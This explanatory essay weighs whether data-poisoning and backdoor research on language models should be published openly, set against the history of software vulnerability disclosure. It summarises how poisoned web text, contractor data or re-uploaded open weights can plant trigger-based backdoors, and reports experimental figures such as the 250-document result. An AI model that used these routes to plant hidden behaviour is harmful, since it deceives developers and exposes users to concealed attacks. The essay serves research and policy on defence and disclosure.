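# Should Data-Poisoning and Backdoor Techniques Against Frontier AI Models Be Published Openly?

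## What poisoning and backdoor attacks are, and what it means to publish one

Data poisoning means putting chosen material into the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Both ideas predate chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers followed. More recent work targets large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants,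 which learn from enormous collections of text.

Researchers who develop such attacks commonly publish them, often in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. People disagree about whether they should, since the details help developers test and defend their models but may also help attackers. People in software security have argued over the same problem since the 1990s and have reached a working settlement, but it depends on the maker of a flawed product being able to repair it and send the repair to users. It is doubtful that developers can do this for a poisoned model.

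### From web page to released model

To build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, developers collect data, filter it, pretrain the model on it, refine the model in post-training and release the result. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI different organisations often carry out different steps. Different people therefore have a chance to tamper at different steps.

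Collection is the most exposed step because of its scale. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, to make the best use of its computing budget, which is more than anyone could read. Most of this text comes from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Common Crawl's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, at 97%. Anything a person posts on the web may therefore be collected for training. In earlier work on web-scale datasets, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Developers also buy data, and Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*,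 written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that a compromised supplier can pass the same bad material to many customers at once.

Filters remove most of what strangers write, though their criteria have little to do with security. They discard pages that are too short, repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. To estimate how much planted text would get past them, Graf and colleagues replaced readers' comments with test text in stored copies of web pages, which avoided altering live sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three shares gives a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of carrying the text into the final dataset.

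That share could still be enough for an attack. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) shows that just 250 documents can plant a backdoor. The estimate overstates the attacker's access in one respect, because it treats every page with comments as open to a stranger's post, while many sites require an account or delete spam. Graf and colleagues also found that the text of automated advertisements never reached the training data, because crawlers do not save it.

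An outsider can do nothing further during pretraining. The model predicts the next token across the whole collection, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Any poison that survived the filters takes effect at this stage. An employee, however, could still alter the data after filtering or change the training code. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code, including third-party libraries, as a capability distinct from control of the data.

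Post-training uses far smaller datasets, which people write or rate. These include answers for the model to imitate, comparisons between answers, and tasks with rewards. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, note that someone who only posts on the web cannot reach these later stages. Contractors can, because developers often hire them to produce this material, and Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate this workforce. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, judge access to post-training data more potent than access to web text but less practical, since developers often check post-training data by hand.

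Releasing a model's parameters gives attackers another route. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall or update copies that already exist. A third party can alter a copy and upload it again, and Hershkovitz describes uploads under names nearly identical to the genuine model's. Anyone who builds a product on the altered copy inherits the alterations. NIST calls tampering directly with the parameters "model poisoning". It requires no poisoned data, although the resulting backdoor may look the same to a user.

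### Degraded models, shifted opinions and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. They then sort these attacks by effect.

Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, until people stop using it. In a 2008 experiment, for example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that also contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such damage is usually easy to notice because standard performance measures fall.

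A subtler attack changes what a model says about one subject without affecting its general ability. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, teaching them, among other things, that California is larger than Texas. When asked after post-training whether Texas had the greater area, the largest model answered that it was slightly smaller. The attack needs no trigger, so everyone who asks gets the wrong answer. The closest category in NIST's taxonomy is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. The fit is loose because this attack can affect every answer on a subject.

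A backdoor, by contrast, is invisible to almost everyone. NIST defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model behave as the adversary chooses when the input follows a particular pattern, here called the trigger. In the harmless version that Zhang and colleagues built, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. When they scored each response individually, they found gibberish in up to 100% of responses to prompts that contained the trigger, even after post-training. On prompts without it, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable by the same measure. They suggest that a publisher might want such a trigger to stop chatbots from reusing its pages. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations can miss them.

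Researchers report the strength of a backdoor as its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the behaviour appears. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allowed. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models that they then trained as agents able to run commands on a computer. They reported that their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command in 92.7% of tests with one kind of trigger. A test counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt cannot be higher and may be much lower.

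Few poisoning or backdoor attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of abuse by users, along with attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and an incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them after release. Hershkovitz wrote in April 2026 that poisoning of the training stages of deployed language models was "largely theoretical". The dispute over publication is therefore mostly about attacks that researchers have built.

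### The vocabulary of disclosure, and why it fits badly

The terms of that dispute come from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw, and a proof of concept is an exploit made to demonstrate the flaw. A patch is a change to the product that removes the vulnerability, and the product's maker, or vendor, can send it to users.

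A person who finds a vulnerability has three options. Full disclosure means publishing the details immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the flaw and publishing later, usually by a deadline. Withholding means keeping some or all of the finding private, such as the method, the code or the poisoned data. These options can overlap. For example, a researcher may warn a vendor, wait for the patch, and still never release the exploit.

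In poisoning research, "vulnerability" can mean two things. A particular model may already contain a backdoor, in which case there is an owner to warn and a product to withdraw. Or a researcher may have shown that a certain kind of training pipeline will absorb poisoned data, in which case every developer who trains on web text may be exposed and no single product is at fault. The experiments by Zhang, Hu, Graf and their colleagues are all of the second kind, since they poisoned models the researchers had trained themselves and didn't report a backdoor in anyone else's.

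The term "patch" fits worst. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and ship the change without altering the rest of the program. A language model also runs on code, but that code mostly specifies how to multiply and add numbers, and no line of it mentions Texas. The model's answers about Texas depend on billions of parameters, which training adjusted a little at a time over the whole collection of text. Deleting a poisoned document from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

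The developer can retrain the model from scratch without the poisoned documents, which Graf and colleagues say may be necessary, but must first identify those documents. Further training of the existing model costs less, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which examines several attackers acting at successive stages, reports that alignment training (post-training meant to make a model behave acceptably) deactivates an earlier backdoor without eliminating it. Yet one of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, a trigger meant to switch off a model's safety training, did not survive ordinary post-training. Graf and colleagues, who taught models to favour one company over another, found that the preference faded under later training, and faded more in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%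 of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, however, found that their triggered commands survived better in larger models.

Later training sometimes partly repairs a backdoored model, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell whether the backdoor is gone or dormant.

### What there is to publish

Researchers who find an attack have more options than publishing it or keeping it secret. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) divides a release into its content, distribution and timing, and lists several options under each. The paper is about faked video and audio, but the same division applies to poisoning research. There, the content falls into roughly five levels.

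| Level | What readers get | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| That an attack is possible | The kind of model, the stage of training and the general effect | A method, and evidence that it works |
| Measured results | The amount of poison, the size of the model, the attack success rate and the number of tries | The method |
| The method | An account of how to make the poisoned material | Programming, and trial and error |
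| Code | Programs that produce the material and test its effect | Computing power to run them, and a way into a pipeline |
| Poisoned data or models | The finished article | A way into a pipeline, or users who will download the model |

NIST's taxonomy falls mostly in the top rows of the table, though it outlines methods in places. Hu and colleagues published results, method and code together. The categories overlap a little, because an attacker can learn from measured results alone which routes deserve effort. The finding that advertisements do not reach training data, for example, reassures developers but also saves attackers time. Research on defence raises a similar question, because describing what a filter catches also reveals what it lets through. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters while preparing material.

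Machine-learning researchers already treat these levels differently. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field, asked which parts of their work researchers must share. 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents wanted code and training data to be shared but would not require it. The question was about research in general, so the answers reflect a habit of mind rather than a considered view on attacks.

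Distribution is the choice of audience. Ovadya and Whittlestone list full public access, access for applicants approved case by case, access for organisations with a recognised safety level, and sharing within informal communities of trusted research groups. A researcher with a new poisoning method might tell the one developer whose model it affects, all the large developers, the operators of the websites and datasets through which the poison would travel, a government institute, or everyone. These groups can respond in different ways, since website operators can tighten their posting rules but only a developer can retrain a model.

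The same scheme's options for timing are immediate release, a fixed date, periodic review of the risk, or waiting for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. Researchers can also release a finding in stages, with the results first and the code months later. In software, the natural event to wait for is a patch. Poisoning has only weaker equivalents, such as a website closing the route, a developer installing a new filter, or a training run on cleaner data ending. None of these protects everyone, because old copies of the poisoned data persist. Hershkovitz notes that datasets built on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia keep a malicious edit long after editors have corrected the live page, so a developer who trains on such a snapshot next year will still take in the poison.

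## How software security moved from secrecy to disclosure with deadlines

The usual practice in software security today is coordinated disclosure, with a deadline that holds whether or not a patch is ready. It grew out of a long dispute between people who wanted to keep flaws secret until vendors had fixed them and people who no longer trusted vendors to fix flaws in secret.

### The complaint behind Bugtraq

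In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread across the early internet. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency responded by forming the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT, later CERT/CC). CERT helped sites recover from break-ins. It also took reports of flaws, checked them, passed them to the vendor and announced them once a fix was available. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that vendors lost nothing by delaying because CERT waited for a fix before publishing. Many flaws went unfixed for years, he wrote, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to disclose flaws publicly.

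People made the same complaint at the time. In February 1994 Barry Shein wrote to a mailing list about the commercial internet that he had told CERT seven months earlier how intruders were recording other people's network sessions. He said that intruders had since broken into "tens of thousands" of sites and little else had happened. John Hawkinson (1994) replied that intruders had used a session-recording program against his site in October. He and his colleagues announced the break-in publicly, against CERT's advice, and heard from many administrators who had the same problem.

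Hawkinson also recommended a mailing list called Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin had started in late 1993. Its subscribers discussed security holes in the Unix operating system in detail, including how to exploit and fix them. Vetted lists for administrators already existed, but anyone could join Bugtraq or read its archive.

Subscribers also objected to what CERT left out of its advisories. In April 1994 one wrote that CERT only named the faulty program and told readers where to get patched versions. Many versions of Unix shared old code, so people running a version the advisory did not mention could not tell whether they had the same bug. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed that the advisories often left him wondering what the bug was.

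The computer scientist Gene Spafford (1994) defended CERT in *FIRST and CERT*, writing that its main job was to help sites after break-ins and that it had too few staff to do much else. He acknowledged that some vendors answered CERT's reports slowly or not at all. CERT had no way to make anyone act on a report.

Bugtraq supplied the missing pressure, according to README's *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of hackers' part in the security industry. In 2000 Elias Levy, the list's moderator, said that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*. Some people thought the list had by then become too cautious. In July 2002 Len Rose announced an unmoderated alternative, Full-Disclosure, in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure*, and complained that Bugtraq had got worse since Chasin handed it over.

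### Culp, Schneier and the worms of 2001

The worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda all spread within about a year, and Microsoft used them to reopen the argument over disclosure. Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), he blamed security researchers for arming the worms' writers.

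Culp assumed that complex software will always contain flaws, so what matters is how people handle them. He wrote that all five worms exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that they used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and code. He argued that publication had not helped defenders, because an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing what caused the headache. He also argued that the publicity had not led users to protect themselves. Vendors had issued patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them.

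He proposed that researchers tell the vendor about a flaw and help while it prepared a patch. They should then publish which products had the flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how users could protect themselves, but leave out instructions for exploiting it. He told CNET that he wanted self-restraint rather than laws.

Schneier's reply starts from what he called the "window of exposure". He imagined a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled people can use. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero, because many users do not install it. The area under the curve corresponds to the harm. Withholding details is meant to keep the curve low, while publishing them is meant to bring the patch sooner and so narrow the curve. The curve's width is roughly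 the exposure time, the period in which attackers know of a flaw and systems remain open to it.

Schneier thought that experience favoured publication. Vendors had ignored flaws when CERT kept them secret, and began to fix them quickly once researchers published. He also argued that researchers had to publish full details. A vendor can deny that a flaw exists if the description is vague, or call it theoretical if the account is scientific but includes no code. Demonstration code also lets outsiders check whether a patch works. He cited Niels Ferguson, who had found a flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and prospective buyers could not judge who was right.

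Levy (2001) had made a related case on Bugtraq that August, asking how the makers of scanning and intrusion-detection tools could recognise an attack that nobody had described to them, and who would decide which of them deserved to know. This answers the aspirin analogy better than Schneier's response does, because it identifies defenders other than the vendor who need the details.

### Which claims could be tested

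Culp's account of where the worms came from could be checked by comparing their code with the published instructions, and this had already been done for Code Red. Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server that the security company eEye had described in a detailed advisory, and critics had called the advisory the origin of the worm. Levy (2001) answered them in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, two months before Culp's essay appeared. He wrote that Code Red exploited the flaw by a different and more sophisticated method than eEye's, and that it was adapted from an earlier worm, which had attacked another flaw in the same server whose details nobody had published.

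Code Red is therefore poor evidence that worm writers depended on published techniques, although Levy did not examine the other worms on Culp's list. He conceded that announcing the flaw seemed to have triggered the worm's release, but he thought Microsoft's own advisory was as likely a trigger as eEye's. If he was right, leaving out the exploit details would not have prevented Code Red.

Culp's point about patches weakens his case in another way. If vendors had issued patches months before the worms, the worms show the danger of leaving detailed exploit instructions in public while users are slow to install available patches. They do not show what happens when researchers publish before a patch exists. Publishing exploits does create a danger, but waiting for the vendor would not have removed it.

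It is harder to establish what would have happened without publication. Culp conceded that capable attackers would still write worms, but predicted that there would almost certainly be fewer incidents. Responding to the CNET interview, a critic writing as security curmudgeon (2001) asked to see the data and claimed that exploits usually pass among attackers for some time before anyone posts them publicly. Schneier likewise held that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor did. Publication helps attackers less if they would have known of the flaw anyway. Eric Rescorla challenged the premise that they would have in 2004, as Cramer (2004) noted in a reply.

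Schneier's claim that publication made vendors fix flaws faster is also testable, but he supported it only by comparing the years before and after full disclosure became common. Much else about the internet changed in those years, and later researchers tried to measure the effect more carefully.

Part of the disagreement was about whose interests should count. Levy admitted on Bugtraq that detailed disclosure benefits people who keep up with security and, in the short term, hurts those who do not. He doubted that those who benefited would give up their advantage to protect everyone else. Culp spoke for Microsoft's customers, many of whom did not keep up with security.

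Culp and Schneier were closer on timing than their language suggests. Both wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, and Schneier favoured setting a publication date a few weeks ahead and keeping to it. He called this full disclosure, but today it would be called coordinated disclosure with full details at the end. He also agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. They still disagreed about whether to publish demonstration code and what a researcher should do when the vendor does not respond. Culp's essay gave no advice on unresponsive vendors. The Linux developer Alan Cox told The Register (2001) that he supported full disclosure when a vendor was unresponsive or when attackers already knew of the flaw. "Just waiting for vendors sadly doesn't work," he wrote.

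### From five days to ninety

Researchers had already begun to write rules for dealing with unresponsive vendors. In June 2000 a hacker known as rain forest puppy (2000) published *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, which set out the terms on which he would publish vulnerabilities from then on. He wrote it because vendors had been complaining that researchers never gave them a chance or had broken some unwritten standard of notice.

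Four months later, rain forest puppy (2000) revised the policy in *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, after more than 400 suggestions from readers. The finder of a flaw emails the vendor, which has five working days to reply. If the vendor does not reply, the finder should publish. If it does, the finder can wait as long as the vendor needs, within reason, provided the vendor sends news at least every five working days. The policy sets no deadline for the patch itself, so a vendor could take months over a difficult repair but could not ignore the finder.

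In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Shawn Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would disclose each reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC had not previously disclosed unpatched flaws, Luening (2000) reported for CNET. The new policy still did not go as far as Bugtraq's position, because CERT/CC would not publish exploits, as Government Technology reported.

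CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that shortening the deadline would not help, because large companies already find it hard to meet. Waiting indefinitely would not work either, because researchers who see no progress tend to publish on their own to pressure the vendor. CERT/CC moves faster when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and more slowly when the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the 45 days run from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot extend the deadline by staying silent. If the vendor does not respond, CERT/CC tries to warn others further down the supply chain.

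Advance warning of a flaw raises the problem of who should receive it. CERT/CC gives early notice to vendors, trusted experts, sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. In 2001 Levy pointed out that an industry alliance connected with CERT sold early notice for $2,500 a year, so in theory an attacker with a company name and a website could buy it. He also recalled earlier closed lists, including one called Zardoz, gave several examples of flaws that had leaked to attackers from small groups, and argued that larger groups leak more.

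The most ambitious attempt at common rules was *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, a draft that Steve Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted in February 2002 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. RFPolicy had mostly governed the finder's behaviour, but the draft also gave duties to the vendor. The vendor would have to acknowledge a report within seven days and should try to fix the flaw within 30. The finder should allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith. If the vendor did nothing, the finder should turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and the two could announce the flaw together.

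Their draft also covered the period after a patch's release, which the worms Culp cited had shown to be dangerous. The vendor could ask others to withhold details that made an exploit easier to write for up to 30 more days. They did not expect this to keep attackers out for long, because anyone who has the patch can compare it with the old program and work out what it repairs. They therefore told vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit.

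McWilliams (2002) reported in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* that Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft in March, after a month, because members of the task force objected that disclosure was not a technical protocol. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, feared that vendors would use such a standard to call researchers irresponsible and draw attention away from their own faulty products. There was also little evidence to support the length of the deadline. Christey (2002) wrote that summer that he knew of no good statistics on how long vendors need to deal with a report.

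Guninski's complaint was partly about the word "responsible", since "responsible disclosure" implies that any other kind is irresponsible. Microsoft replaced the term with "coordinated disclosure" in 2010. Researchers do not always treat the two terms as synonyms. *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen) calls disclosure responsible when the finder gives the vendor a grace period, and coordinated when an intermediary such as CERT/CC also takes part.

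A finder's log in their paper shows how the process can fail even when a vendor answers promptly. On 11 October 2011 the finder told the software company CyberLink about a flaw, and the company replied the same day and asked for a proof of concept. On 27 October the finder also reported the flaw to CERT. CyberLink updated the product on 9 November, but the proof of concept still worked on the new version. A month later, having heard nothing more, the finder published it. Without a working proof of concept, the finder could not have known that the update had failed, which was Schneier's point about demonstration code.

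### Google Project Zero

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. It gave vendors 90 days before disclosing a flaw, twice as long as CERT/CC did. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team had caused controversy by exposing flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products when the companies missed the deadline. In February 2015 it softened the rule by giving vendors extra days if they had scheduled a patch for the two weeks after the deadline, and by no longer letting deadlines fall on weekends or public holidays.

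Later revisions aimed more at protecting users than at pressing vendors. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* explained that from 2020 Project Zero waited the full 90 days by default, even when a patch came early, so that vendors would produce more thorough patches and users would have time to install them. In 2021 it began to hold back technical details for another 30 days, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported. This delay is close to the grace period that Christey and Wysopal proposed in 2002, and it addresses the problem Culp observed, that users are slow to install patches.

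Under its current disclosure policy, Google Project Zero (2019) gives each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. It publishes its report 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets that deadline, and at the deadline otherwise. It shortens the 90 days to seven when it finds that attackers are already using the flaw against users.

| Rules | Who learns first | Time before publication | If the vendor does nothing |
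|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0, by rain forest puppy | The vendor | No fixed limit while the vendor stays in touch | The finder publishes after five working days without a reply |
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | The vendor, and others who can help or are at risk | 45 days, with exceptions | CERT/CC publishes, but without an exploit |
| Christey and Wysopal, 2002 draft | The vendor, through a coordinator if necessary | 30 days to fix the flaw, then up to 30 more before details | The finder and a coordinator announce the flaw |
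| Google Project Zero, since 2021 | The vendor | Up to 90 days to fix the flaw, then 30 more before details | The team publishes the details at 90 days |

The periods in the table have become a convention. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and issuing advisories. It is voluntary and sets no general deadline, so a finder whose report goes unanswered must still turn to a coordinator or publish.

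### Legal duties and machine-made reports

Governments have since turned parts of this practice into law. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that US civilian agencies and many federal contractors must have a policy for receiving flaw reports. Since 2016, France has protected people who report flaws in good faith and only to the national security agency, ANSSI, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

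China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products restrict finders much more. A vendor that learns of a flaw must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Finders normally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a remedy, and they may not pass an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation other than the vendor. The state therefore learns of flaws before they are fixed. A government can use such reports to warn its own agencies, but it could also use them for espionage, which makes Levy's question about who should receive early warnings more serious.

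Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send a first warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. According to HackerOne, manufacturers must also adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure, with full compliance due in December 2027. A researcher who demonstrates an attack in a laboratory does not trigger the reporting duty, because it falls on manufacturers and depends on actual exploitation.

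In 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it tells the public within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires. Part of the reason is that software makers build on one another's code. Even if a vendor promptly fixes a shared component, users of other products that contain it stay exposed until those products adopt the fix. Early notice lets the makers of those products know to expect a fix.

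Project Zero does not release technical details or a proof of concept with these notices. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reported Willis's argument that the notices would not help attackers for this reason. But rain forest puppy had argued in RFPolicy that announcing a problem without its details was futile, because other people would then look for it and might not follow the same rules when they found it. A product's name helps them little if the product is large, but more if it is small or if tools have made searching easier.

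AI has made it easier to search software for flaws. The trial also covers Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero that uses AI to find flaws, so its reports carry the same 90-day deadline as those from people. Vendors also receive many reports written with AI, often of little value. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, Google cut its standard rewards for Chrome flaws in 2026 because AI tools make it easy to produce detailed reports with little substance. It now asks for short reports with a clear proof of concept and gives extra consideration to those that suggest a fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, temporarily stopped taking submissions.

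In 2001 Schneier wanted researchers to write demonstration code because vendors would not believe them without it. Vendors now ask for it, because a working exploit is a quick way to tell a real flaw from a plausible description. Disclosure deadlines have not been adjusted for the volume of reports. A 90-day deadline runs from the day a report arrives, and a small team of maintainers with hundreds of reports may spend much of that time working out which are genuine.

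Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, relaunched the Bugtraq list in August of the same year at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas (Bugtraq, 2026). The list is still moderated.

### What the deadlines assume

CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated disclosure as a process for taking a flaw through a series of steps with as little harm as possible. Someone finds the flaw, someone changes the code or configuration, and someone delivers the change to the affected systems. The process needs an identifiable vendor, a fix and a way to deliver it, and software does not always have all three. In 2001, Levy asked what a finder should do if the vendor no longer maintained the product or no longer existed. In those cases, nobody could use a deadline to pressure the vendor.

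People who find flaws in AI models often have the opposite difficulty, because too many organisations may need to know. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Researchers had repeatedly asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers. The researchers often had to file a separate report with each developer, on different forms, because recipients do not share reports by default. This problem is acute for a poisoning technique that works on any pipeline fed with web text.

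Even a single developer may struggle to confirm the report. Christey and Wysopal expected the vendor to reproduce a flaw before repairing it. Cattell and colleagues point out that models behave probabilistically and lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. Companies also change the models behind their services without showing users which version they are using, so a finder may not be able to tell whether the developer fixed a problem or just replaced the model. These conditions would make it hard to verify a backdoor that appears in only some of the tests that include its trigger.

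The lack of a ready fix is more serious. A deadline puts pressure on a vendor because the vendor can act before it expires. Christey and Wysopal already recognised that 30 days might be too short when the problem lay in a product's design, and CERT/CC allows more time for flaws in technical standards. Poisoning resembles these cases. The remedies Cattell and colleagues list for a flawed model are retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. If a developer cannot do any of these in 90 days, the deadline may still push it to filter its data better, but its existing models will be just as vulnerable when the flaw is published.

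How a fix reaches users depends on how they use the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, which most software vendors cannot do, so Culp's complaint about uninstalled patches would not apply. Delivering a fix for an open-weight model is harder than delivering a software patch was in 2001, because releasing a corrected version does not change the copies already in circulation.

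Schneier had made an exception for flaws of roughly this kind. He defended publishing the details of flaws as the only way to make vendors act, but he opposed it for critical systems, such as air traffic control, that were hard to fix and whose exploitation would cause serious harm.

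## The case for publishing openly

In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, helped to publish the largest poisoning experiment to date. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Schneier's exception might seem to cover this kind of research, because a poisoned language model is hard to repair. The researchers explained why they thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, and much of the case for openness depends on whether their reasons hold.

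### What 250 documents could do

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. If success depends on the percentage, larger models are safer, because they learn from more text and so the attacker has to supply more poison.

Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times to account for chance,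 producing 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used the same harmless backdoor as Zhang and colleagues, which makes a model output gibberish when it sees a trigger. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the average increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size. Because these figures are averages, they don't give an attack success rate.

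For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also poisoned the post-training of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, so that it would obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to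 the attack success rate.

The main experiment tested only a backdoor that produced gibberish, and only before post-training. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it at that stage. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

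Later results suggest that more complicated behaviour does need more poison. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command, and tested smaller amounts of poison on a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. When they poisoned 0.1% of the data, it worked on 20% of prompts within 32 attempts and about 4% on a single attempt. They trained only one model at each level, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

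The same experiment shows that testing before post-training can also understate a threat. At the 0.1% level, the trigger worked on 0.2% of prompts after pretraining and on 22.5% after the first stage of post-training, again within 32 attempts.

### The authors' reasons for publishing

Souly and colleagues acknowledged in their ethics statement that their paper could make attackers more likely to try poisoning, and activists who want to sabotage AI training have since cited it. The researchers thought the added risk was small because they had not shown an attack that survived realistic post-training, were not releasing code or data, and were using an attack that Zhang and colleagues had already published.

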